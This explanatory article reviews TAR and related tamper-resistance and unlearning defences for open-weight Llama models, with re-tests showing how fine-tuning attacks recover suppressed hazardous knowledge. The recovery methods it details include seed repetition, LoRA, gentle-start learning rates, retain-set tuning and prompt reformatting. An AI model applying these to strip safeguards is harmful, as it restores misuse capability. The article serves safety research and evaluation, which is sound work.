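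The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Its final results come from retrained models because the authors found hazardous text in the supposedly harmless part of their original training data. Qi and colleagues separately re-tested two of the public checkpoints.

### Meta-learning and self-destructing models

TAR reverses the idea behind MAML, an algorithm introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). MAML uses two nested loops to train starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on a sample task. The outer loop measures the copy's error on fresh examples of that task and changes the starting weights to reduce that error. After many rounds, the starting weights may not do any one task well, but a little fine-tuning makes them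 good at each.

Finn also co-authored *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which reversed this approach. The paper proposed "task blocking", which means training a model to be hard to adapt to a harmful task but still useful for the desired ones. Its algorithm, MLAC, also simulates fine-tuning in an inner loop, but its outer loop raises the fine-tuned copy's loss on the harmful task. The researchers tried to stop a very small version of BERT, an early language model used to classify text, from learning to identify people's gender. Training against 16 simulated steps produced a block that held against up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

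Llama-3-8B-Instruct is far larger than a classifier and writes text, so it can misbehave in many more ways. Tamirisa and colleagues kept the two loops, changed the loss in the outer one, and added a first stage.

### Stage one: Random Mapping

TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which need not withstand fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues designed a safeguard they call Random Mapping. They assign every token in the vocabulary its own fixed random vector, *r*(*t*), and train the model so that its representations of hazardous text line up with these vectors:

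$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \left|\frac{h_\theta(t) \cdot r(t)}{\lVert h_\theta(t)\rVert\,\lVert r(t)\rVert}\right|\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the representation and the random vector, averaged over tokens of hazardous text. Because of the vertical bars, a representation pointing directly away from the random vector counts as much as one pointing along it. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, is the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set.

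RMU uses one target vector at one layer, while Random Mapping uses a different vector for each token and applies the loss at every layer. A token's target does not depend on the surrounding words, so a representation that reached its target would identify the token but contain no information about its context. This would leave the model with little information for predicting the next token.

### Stage two: attacking a copy

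Each round of the second stage has four steps:

1. The developer picks one of several simulated attacks and runs it on a copy of the model for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the way, for example after every fourth step, the developer measures a tamper-resistance loss on the copy, using hazardous text that the attack did not train on.
3. The developer measures a retain loss on the original model.
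4. The developer changes the original weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses, and discards the copy.

Measuring at intervals saves a great deal of computing, because a single 64-step attack also contains a 4-step attack, an 8-step attack and so on. The developer can train against many lengths by simulating only the longest attack, although the shorter attacks are not independent of one another. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds, or 48,000 simulated steps of fine-tuning.

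In symbols, the second stage looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim A_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

$A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, attack(θ) is the weights after one of them, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, and $D_{\text{TR}}$ is the held-out hazardous text. The two λs set how much each part counts. The retain loss is

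$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights at the end of stage one. Its first part rewards good prediction of harmless text. The second keeps the model's representations of that text close to what they were, as in RMU.

One part of the TAR objective requires the model to be safe after a simulated attack has changed its weights, and the other requires it to be useful with its weights from before the attack. No term requires the model to be useful afterwards. The objective averages over the simulated attacks rather than using the worst one.

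For biosecurity, $A_{\text{train}}$ contained six attacks, all of which fine-tuned the full set of weights rather than using LoRA. They used two collections of hazardous text and a mixed schedule that started with harmless text.

Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer simulations gave longer-lasting protection. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing defences and attacks, the version of TAR in one other widely used codebase simulates only one step. Other researchers' results for "TAR" may therefore come from a weaker method.

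### The first-order shortcut

To lower the tamper-resistance loss, the developer needs to know how a small change in the original weights would affect the attacked copy. Write the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), where Δ(θ) is the total change that the attack makes. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = \left(I + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g$$

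Here *g* is the gradient of the loss at the attacked weights, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *g* unchanged. The matrix ∂Δ/∂θ describes how the attack's change to the weights would differ if the starting weights were slightly different. It has a row and a column for each of the 8 billion weights. Software can compute its effect on *g* without storing the whole matrix, but this requires working backwards through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a lot of memory and time.

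TAR leaves this matrix out and uses *g* alone. The developer works out which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies the same change to the original. Finn and colleagues had tried this first-order approximation with MAML and found that it did almost as well as the full calculation on an image recognition test.

In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) explained why the first-order approximation loses so little. The gradient at the end of the path already depends on the steps that led there. They calculated that, for small steps, the approximation keeps half of the effect that makes the model learn quickly. Their calculation assumes that both loops use the same kind of loss, which is not true of TAR. The approximation is also biased, and according to *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), the bias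 of first-order MAML cannot be removed.

The approximation is less accurate for weights that an attack pulls harder. Suppose an attack pulls one weight toward some value and closes 10% of the remaining gap at each step. After 64 steps, only 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, of any change to the starting weight survives, but the approximation assumes that all of it does. If the attack closes only 0.1% of the gap at each step, 94% of the change survives and the approximation is close. A real attack moves billions of weights that affect one another, so the example can't show how much this error matters for Llama 3. It does suggest that the method has to be tested by experiment, since the mathematics does not guarantee that it works.

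### Why TAR maximises entropy

MLAC's outer loop negates the attacker's cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for the correct next token. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on Llama 3, they ran into two problems. The first was the runaway training that also affects gradient difference. The second, specific to simulated attacks, was that the model learned to make the attacker's loss shoot up in the first few steps while the loss at later steps stayed low, so an attacker would only have to keep training.

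TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and $p_v$ is the probability of that token. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, the maximum is about 11.76. The tamper-resistance loss is −*H*.

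Suppose a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives 97% probability to a wrong token and 1% to each of the others, including the right one. The cross-entropy is 4.6, which looks like an excellent defence, but the entropy is only 0.17. If the model gives each token 25%, the cross-entropy falls to 1.39 and the entropy rises to 1.39, its maximum. Negating the attacker's loss therefore favours confident wrong predictions, whereas maximising entropy favours equal probability for every token.

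With entropy as the target, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high along the whole simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this but did not prove why it happens. Part of the reason may be that entropy has a maximum. When the outer loop averages over points along an attack, one huge loss at an early point can make up for low losses later, but only if the loss has no cap. However, the researchers saw the same early spike when they capped the cross-entropy, so the cap can't be the whole explanation.

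They also adapted MLAC to Llama 3 as a full baseline, with the cap in place. Its biosecurity score averaged 50.6% after attack, a recovered share of 56%, and its MMLU score fell to 49.1%. An adaptation of SOPHON, a related method designed for image models, resisted attack well but scored 27.2% on MMLU, barely above guessing, which is the kind of loss in general ability that a retain set is meant to prevent.

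The entropy target also held for longer than the simulated attacks lasted. In one biosecurity attack of 1,000 steps, the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for roughly the first 200 steps, three times the simulated length. The attacker's loss never fell below 7 during the attack, a probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct token. The same attack broke LLMU, an unlearning method that raises the model's loss on hazardous text, in under 20 steps.

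When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the 1,000-step attack with the training text in different orders, the loss stayed high for the first 500 steps every time and varied after that. They claimed resistance to thousands of steps in the preprint's abstract, but changed this to hundreds in the conference version.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues built separate TAR models for biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the others. The attacks lasted 500 steps by default, nearly eight times as long as those simulated in training. They differed in their training text, how they updated the weights and several other settings. The researchers ran each attack three times and averaged the results. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, leaving out the subjects closest to the one being removed.

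| Subject | Model | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 100% |
| | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 88% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 22% |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 100% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 92% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 9% |
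| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 100% |
| | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 80% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 17% |

On biosecurity, the undefended model scores 45.5 points above guessing (70.5 − 25). RMU and TAR looked nearly the same before the attacks, but attackers recovered an average of 39.9 of those points (64.9 − 25), or 88%, from RMU and 10.2 points (35.2 − 25), or 22%, from TAR.

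Two of the 26 attacks were quite mild, using only text from outside the forget set, but they still raised RMU's biosecurity score to 68% and 60%. TAR stayed at 24% under both. It also stayed at 24% under two attacks that used hazardous text from a collection not included in its training, which is good evidence that its resistance was not limited to the documents it was trained on.

Tamirisa and colleagues also ran the two stages separately on the biosecurity model:

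| Training | MMLU before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random Mapping alone is about as fragile as RMU. The second row is stranger, because attacking the model made it worse at biosecurity. This happens because the objective measures safety only on attacked copies, so training does not require the released model to lack the knowledge. An attacker who noticed could use the released model unchanged, at 47.3%. Tamirisa and colleagues describe both stages as critical to tamper resistance, but in these figures the first stage removes the knowledge from the released model and contributes almost nothing to the average after attack.

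### What the averages conceal

The biosecurity average of 35.2% covers two distinct groups of attacks. In 18 of the 26, the score ended at 30% or below, close to guessing, and in the other eight it ended between 43% and 68%. For deliberate removal, the relevant result is the worst one, 68%, which is a recovered share of about 95%. RMU's worst result was 71%, so TAR is 3 points better than RMU in the worst case, compared with about 30 points better on average.

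The attack that reached 68% and another that reached 62% used LoRA, but TAR had trained only against full fine-tuning. LoRA uses little memory, which makes it a natural choice for an attacker with modest equipment. Two more attacks, which reached 60% and 61%, fine-tuned all the weights with settings outside the range TAR had simulated. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and attribute them to the method's sensitivity to the attacks it trains on.

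An average also depends on which attacks the testers include. Only two of the 26 attacks used LoRA. If half had used it and succeeded as well as those two did, the same model would have averaged about 49%.

Tamirisa and colleagues expect that developers can patch such gaps by adding the missing attack to the simulations, and they give one example. An attack that combined a phase of harmless text with a phase of hazardous text had broken earlier versions of TAR, bringing the biosecurity score back to 58.7%. After they included a 64-step version of this attack in training, the 500-step version reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is encouraging for the defender, who can improve the model against attacks nobody had designed it for. But the result still depends heavily on whether the defender thought of the right attacks before release, and attackers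 can keep inventing new ones afterwards.

TAR had less knowledge to protect in chemistry and cybersecurity than in biosecurity, which helps explain why the results look better, with worst cases of 38% and 36%. Undefended Llama 3 scored 47.8% on chemistry and 46.4% on cybersecurity, compared with 70.5% on biosecurity. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among the four options, these scores mean that it knows about 30% of the chemistry answers and 61% of the biosecurity answers. The undefended chemistry score is only 22.8 points above guessing, so a worst case of 38% is still a recovered share of 57%. The worst-case recovered share for cybersecurity is 51%.

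One comparison method meant to remove chemistry knowledge left the model's chemistry score at 50.0%, slightly above where it started. TAR's chemistry score was 1.3 points lower after the attacks than before them. Differences this small are best ignored. Tamirisa and colleagues also had no collection of hazardous chemistry or cybersecurity text that was new to TAR, so those tests show less about how it handles new data.

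### Costs

TAR reduced the models' general knowledge. MMLU scores fell by 12.6 points in the biosecurity model, 11.7 in the chemistry model and 7.5 in the cybersecurity model, an average of 10.6. RMU lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. A developer who spends heavily to train a model would probably hesitate to accept so large a loss, especially to protect one subject at a time.

Developers can lower the weight λ_TR to preserve more general knowledge in exchange for weaker protection. The biosecurity model in the main results used a weight of 4. With a weight of 1, MMLU fell by 4.8 points instead of 12.6, the average biosecurity score after attack was 39.9% instead of 35.2%, and the recovered share was 33% instead of 22%. Raising the weight from 1 to 4 therefore accounted for more than half of the MMLU loss in the main results.

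People who download open models often want to adapt them, and TAR allows this in at least one case. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, its score on MMLU's economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry model behaved similarly.

The outcome is different when hazardous text gets into the training data. Where TAR kept an attacked model's hazardous knowledge low, the model's general knowledge was low too. The whole model breaks, much as the title *Self-Destructing Models* suggests. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable, since preserving a model's usefulness after an attack is the attacker's problem. But they point out that honest users would have to keep such text out of their own data or end up with a poor model, and keeping it out could be hard for someone working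 in ordinary biology. A WMDP score of 25% after an attack may also come from a model that can no longer answer questions on any subject, which is enough to frustrate that attacker but doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

Tamirisa and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 processors to train the 8B model with TAR, and they describe the heavy computation required as an obstacle to protecting larger models. They say tamper resistance increases the initial effort needed for misuse but attackers can eventually get around it, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

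### TAR for refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues also used the second stage to protect refusals, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's existing refusal training as the initial safeguard. The simulated attacks fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers for 64 steps. The outer loop ran for 100 rounds and used a different tamper-resistance loss, which applied direct preference optimization to the attacked copy and rewarded it for still assigning a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer to the same request.

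They tested the result with five attacks, each of which made ten passes over 541 conversations where an assistant complies with harmful instructions. Afterwards they used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and counted how often these succeeded. Three of the models they compared were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Model | MT-Bench before attack (out of 10) | Jailbreak success before attack | Jailbreak success after attack, average |
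|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Representation Rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

Representation Rerouting was the best of the three before the fine-tuning attacks and the worst after them, so resistance to jailbreaks is a poor guide to resistance to fine-tuning. TAR did best after the attacks, but prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model that Meta released. The TAR model also lost 1.8 points on MT-Bench and became more than twice as easy to jailbreak before anyone had tampered with it. Most users never tamper with a model, so releasing this version could easily do more harm than good. Tamirisa and colleagues say that resisting jailbreaks before tampering was not their priority, and suggest combining TAR with Representation Rerouting.

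The method fell short even though the training seems to have reached its goal. By the end of the 100 rounds, copies preferred the refusal almost every time throughout the simulated attacks. The real attacks used different harmful conversations and ran longer, and the preference did not last through them.

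## Re-testing TAR: what small changes revealed

The first results for TAR came from the team that built it. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues from Princeton and Google published new tests of the models that team had released. They chose TAR and RepNoise because both papers defined the attacker clearly and described conditions under which the defence fails. For TAR, they tested only the biosecurity version, the one Llama 3 checkpoint available to them, and left out the refusal version because its reported benefit was marginal. At the time, the TAR preprint claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on 28 attacks.

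### Five runs instead of one

Two runs of the same fine-tuning attack can produce quite different models, because the training program shuffles its examples in an order set by a number called the random seed. Qi and colleagues ran three 1,000-step attacks from the preprint five times each, with different seeds. They used the TAR team's own code and the newer of its two biosecurity checkpoints.

According to the preprint, two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought the WMDP biosecurity score back to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of the five runs scored above 60% for all three attacks, a recovered share of more than three quarters. The preprint's figures all fell within the range of the new runs but did not show how wide that range was.

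Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the problem to a software library that ignored the random seeds they had set and used its own default. As a result, their test attacks presented the hazardous text only in orders that the simulated attacks had used during TAR's training. The early tests therefore measured resistance to familiar orders, which an attacker has no reason to use.

If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, an attacker who tries it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten tries raise the chance to 89%. Qi and colleagues put the computation for one of these attacks at no more than about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is roughly a millionth of the computation used to pretrain Llama 3 8B, which was about 7 × 10²³ operations by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

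Zhang (2025) also found this inconsistency in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT master's thesis that tested TAR against full fine-tuning and against methods that use less compute by training only a small number of parameters. Models with TAR were harder to tamper with than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some starting conditions and failed from others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because one success is enough for misuse.

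### Other code and other text

Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks on TAR with a widely used training library instead of the TAR team's custom program. The attacks and their settings were nominally the same, but the attacks generally recovered more of the biosecurity score, and their results varied less from run to run. Two programs can follow the same description and still differ in undocumented details, so a defender who tests with an unusual program may end up measuring that program's weakness rather than the safeguard's strength.

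They also fine-tuned the TAR model on only the retain set. This recovered much of the WMDP biosecurity score, whichever program they used. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested the same kind of text, the score stayed at 24%. The new attack ran longer and started with smaller updates.

Qi and colleagues argue that if training had really removed some knowledge, fine-tuning on text without that knowledge could not restore it. On this view, TAR had left the biosecurity knowledge in the model. The argument is sound, but the retain set tests it imperfectly because its text is also related to biology. Tamirisa and colleagues built the forget and retain sets from a large text collection filtered for relevance to biology. A language model labelled each passage as cellular biology or not, and the cellular biology passages became the forget set. Some of the 42,426 passages left for the retain set could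 still help with WMDP questions.

That explanation accounts less well for another result, in which fine-tuning the biosecurity model on biology text also brought back its chemistry and cybersecurity scores under some settings and seeds. Biology passages can't teach computer security, so the model must have had that knowledge all along. At least some of the drop in its WMDP scores therefore came from damage that further training could repair.

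### Why a gentle start defeats TAR

Some of the original attacks did fail in some runs. To find out why, Qi and colleagues recorded the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes, throughout several attacks. On the TAR model, the gradient was very large during the first few steps, and the attacker's loss rose sharply at the same time. The researchers suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the attack broke the model instead of retraining it.

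A model with a single weight *w* shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker's loss is ½*kw*², which is lowest at *w* = 0, and *k* sets how steep the loss is. The gradient is *kw*. If the attacker multiplies the gradient by a factor *s* to get the size of the update, the new weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - s\,k\,w = (1 - sk)\,w$$

When *sk* is 0.3, each update leaves 70% of the distance to the minimum, so the attack soon gets there. When *sk* is 3, each update multiplies the distance by −2, so the weight lands twice as far away on the other side of the minimum. Three updates take the distance from 1 to −8. The second attack has the same aim as the first and fails only because its updates are too large.

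TAR seems to make the loss very steep around the released weights, so an attack that starts with updates of the usual size overshoots. Smaller initial updates can move the model out of the steep region without overshooting. Qi and colleagues designed an attack that starts this way. Its loss fell smoothly towards zero without the early spike, and it recovered much of the biosecurity score far more consistently than the original attacks, with about the same amount of computation.

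The six attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues simulated during training all began at full strength, so TAR was not trained against attacks that start gently. The diagnosis also suggests another explanation for their 1,000-step attack in which the loss never fell below 7. They presented the high loss as the training objective working as intended, but the first updates may equally have wrecked the model, which would fit their observation that general knowledge was also low after failed attacks. This still counts as a success for the defender, but it depends on the attacker not noticing a problem that is obvious in a graph of the loss.

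### RepNoise under the same tests

RepNoise's published checkpoint is a version of Llama 2, so its results are evidence about the method more than about Llama 3. Its developers based their claim of resistance on the model still refusing over 90% of harmful test questions after their attacks. Their test had no randomness, because the program kept the training examples in a fixed order and always picked the most likely next token when answering.

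Qi and colleagues first reproduced the reported result exactly. Then they turned on shuffling, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. In two of the three attack versions, the worst run left the model about as harmful as an attacked Llama 2 without RepNoise. With the standard training library, the protected model was as vulnerable as the unprotected one.

They also found mistakes in the original code that may have weakened the attack. The code trained the model to predict the questions and the padding (filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long), when it should have trained it to predict only the answers. Also, 75.3% of the test items appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. To check whether this overlap mattered, they built an attack set and a test set of 699 questions that shared no items with each other or with the training data. Attacks on the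 two models again gave similar results.

Even fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues tried two such sets, one written in the voice of an obedient assistant and one selected from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions that had weakened Llama 2's refusals in earlier work. These examples could hardly have taught the model the contents of a wide range of harmful answers, which counts against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information from a model's representations.

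### Two checkpoints and a contaminated dataset

The usual WMDP test gives the model a question in plain text and compares the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The first TAR biosecurity checkpoint, v1, scored 24% on this test, about what guessing would give. Qi and colleagues then changed the format of the questions without changing the weights. They added the marker Llama 3 uses for the start of a text, wrapped the question in the model's chat format, or did both. The table shows WMDP biosecurity accuracy in each case.

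| Format of the question | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Plain text with start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat format with start marker | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

The start marker alone raised v1's score by almost 16 points. The chat-format rows understate the models' knowledge, as the drop for the original model shows. In a conversation, a model tends to reply in sentences, so its first token is often not a letter. Qi and colleagues therefore let v1 write full answers and had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identify the option chosen in each. Its accuracy was then above 45%, a recovered share of more than 40%, without any tampering.

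The TAR team found the likely cause in its own training data. *tamper-resistance*, the method's public code repository (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), lists the first release on August 7, 2024, and a notice of data contamination on October 14. One part of the retain set, a collection of instructions and answers called Magpie-Align, contained a lot of material that belonged in the forget set, so the model was trained both to forget this knowledge and to keep it. Because the misplaced material consisted of instructions and answers, it may also explain why the knowledge came out in a conversation but not in a plain-text test.

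The team cleaned the data, trained a new model with the same method and settings, and released it as v2. The correction worked, although it had a drawback. v2 scored close to 25% in every format in the table, and answering in full sentences did not raise its score either.

Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 basic biology questions, such as what microbiology is or how to define enzymes, and checked by hand that none related to weapons. The v2 model often answered with strings of unrelated word fragments, pieces of program code and characters from several alphabets. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity (higher is worse) under GPT-2, an older language model. The original model's answers scored 3.8, v1's 5.0 and v2's 16.4. With the start marker added, v2's score rose to 91.6, while the original model's hardly changed.

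Part of v1's better fluency on biology may therefore have come from the contamination. Once the retain set no longer taught the model forget-set material, TAR suppressed basic biology along with hazardous biology, making v2 useless to a student in a first-year course.

### Damage outside biosecurity

The TAR paper measured general ability mainly with MMLU. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, and MATH contains harder mathematics problems. BBH contains reasoning tasks chosen because language models found them difficult, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. The last two rows show how often the model complies with harmful requests, so higher numbers are worse in those rows.

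| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR v1 | TAR v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| SORRY-Bench, compliance | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI, compliance | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

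MMLU is multiple choice, so it reveals little about a model's other abilities. GSM8K requires several sentences of working that lead to a number. Some of the lost marks on GSM8K are due to formatting, because the scoring program looks for the result after a fixed marker. But the sample answers that Qi and colleagues printed would be wrong in any format. One begins with a few words about the ducks in the question and then breaks into fragments.

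The researchers tested each model with and without the start marker, and these figures are the better results. Adding the marker cut v2's BBH score from 24.9% to 0.2% and its HumanEval score from 21.1% to zero, while the original model's scores on both tests changed by little more than a point. Someone using v2 in an ordinary program might easily get the worse results without knowing why.

The rise in compliance is more troubling for a safety method. Even before any tampering, the protected model had less knowledge of hazardous biology but complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. On HEx-PHI, v2 gave a fully harmful answer to 18.8% of the instructions, more than four times the original model's rate. Refusal was not an aim of TAR's biosecurity training, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of the effect of Meta's refusal training, much as models do after ordinary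 fine-tuning.

### How the claim changed

Qi and colleagues kept to the attacker described in the TAR paper, using only fine-tuning in runs of 1,000 steps, the preprint's default. Even counting all five runs of an attack, the total is 5,000 steps, which equals the longest single attack that TAR withstood, according to the preprint. They checked with the developers of both methods that their versions were correct, and focused their tests on v2 at the TAR team's request. They also credited both teams with early progress on a hard problem, and acknowledged that the methods may increase the resources an attacker needs in some cases and that later versions may do better.

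Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the re-test's main finding. The conference version of their TAR paper cites the re-test, confirms that results at 1,000 steps depend on the order of the data, and reports new experiments with a lower step limit. The table compares the two versions on biosecurity.

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
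| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
| TAR's average score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| RMU's average score after attack | 57.7% | 64.9% |

TAR's average got slightly worse even though the attacks became shorter, but its lead over RMU grew from 26 points to 30. After the corrections to the data and the seeds, TAR still resisted this set of attacks much better than earlier methods, though the claim about its absolute resistance shrank by a factor of about ten.

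The new figures still average three runs with different seeds, a weakness that the re-test exposed. An attack that scored 25%, 25% and 65% would count as 38%, although the attacker would keep the third model. The shorter limit of 500 steps also leaves open whether TAR resists gentle attacks. The attack that Qi and colleagues designed ran for 1,000 steps, so it doesn't directly disprove a claim about 500. But its loss declined steadily and never stayed on the high plateau that protects TAR in the first 500 steps, so there is little reason to expect the shorter limit to stop it.

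### Naming the attacker

Qi and colleagues use the burglary rating for safes as a comparison, which specifies a set of tools and a time. The TAR preprint gave the time, in steps, but was much less specific about the tools. "Fine-tuning" covers LoRA, which both teams found breaks TAR, as well as runs where the learning rate rises gradually at the start, and any choice of training text. The evidence supports a narrower rating, that TAR usually holds for 500 steps against full fine-tuning that starts at the full learning rate. The rating should also include a number of attempts, because someone attacking a downloaded model can start again from a fresh copy as often as the budget allows, whereas a burglar who fails has to come back another night and may get caught.

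Qi and colleagues also object to the preprint's use of an average, because 20 of its 28 attacks on the biosecurity model were variations of fine-tuning on one collection of text. They want defenders to report the worst result over repeated runs and to include attacks designed for the specific defence being tested, such as the gentle attack they designed for TAR. They point out that research on image classifiers had the same problem for a decade, as slight changes to attacks broke defences published at leading conferences.

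They also see value in a safeguard that holds up only when users aren't trying to remove it, provided its developers say that this is all it does. Some evidence suggests TAR meets this standard, since fine-tuning on economics texts barely raised the model's biosecurity score. But the retain-set result limits even that claim. Ordinary fine-tuning often starts with small updates, and a biologist who adapted the model to harmless papers in this way could unintentionally restore much of the suppressed knowledge.

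## Eight unlearning methods compared under attack

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods more briefly than Qi and colleagues examined their two defences, but used the same starting model, forget set and attacks for all eight. The methods were gradient difference, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, RepNoise, ELM, Representation Rerouting, TAR and PullBack & proJect (PB&J). PB&J searches for projections of the model's activations that do the most damage on the forget set while barely changing the model's outputs on the retain set.

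The researchers had 65 models, made up of eight checkpoints from each of the eight methods and the TAR team's public v2 model. They tuned the training to make each method unlearn gradually, so the models cover many degrees of unlearning.

### The unlearning score

The unlearning score, which subtracts a model's loss of general usefulness from its loss of hazardous knowledge, has this formula:

$$S = \frac{\big[W(M) - W(M')\big] - \big[U(M) - U(M')\big]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

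*M* is the original model and *M′* is the unlearned one. *W* is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. *U* is a weighted average, on a scale from 0 to 1, of scores on MMLU (25%), AGIEval (25%) and MT-Bench (50%).

The original Llama 3 scored 0.64 on MMLU, 0.41 on AGIEval and 0.78 on MT-Bench, so its usefulness was 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78, or 0.6525. The best Representation Rerouting checkpoint, for example, scored 0.61, 0.44 and 0.76, which gives 0.6425. It lost 0.01 of usefulness, while its WMDP accuracy fell by 0.44, from 0.70 to 0.26. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

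TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.42, almost as much, but its score was only 0.09. Nearly all of the penalty came from MT-Bench, where it got 1.2 out of 10. Qi and colleagues measured an MT-Bench drop of only 1.5 points for TAR v2, and a drop of that size would have put TAR's score near 0.66. They reported results from the better of two prompt formats, and v2's output is much worse in one than in the other, so formatting may explain the gap between the two MT-Bench results.

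### Eleven attacks

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Four of these were automated searches for text that would improve the model's answers, and the researchers wrote the fifth by hand. The other six were tampering attacks. One disturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens, one disturbed the activations at a later layer, and one pruned some of the weights. The last three fine-tuned the model, one with LoRA on harmless encyclopedia text, one with LoRA on biology papers, and one with full fine-tuning on biology papers.

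Each attack had to work for every question at once, because an attack fitted to a single question could push the model towards the right letter whether or not the model's weights contained the relevant knowledge. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for each method's best checkpoint, and the share recovered after the best tampering attack.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share | Unlearning score |
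|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | – | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 71% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 87% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 89% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 0.95 |
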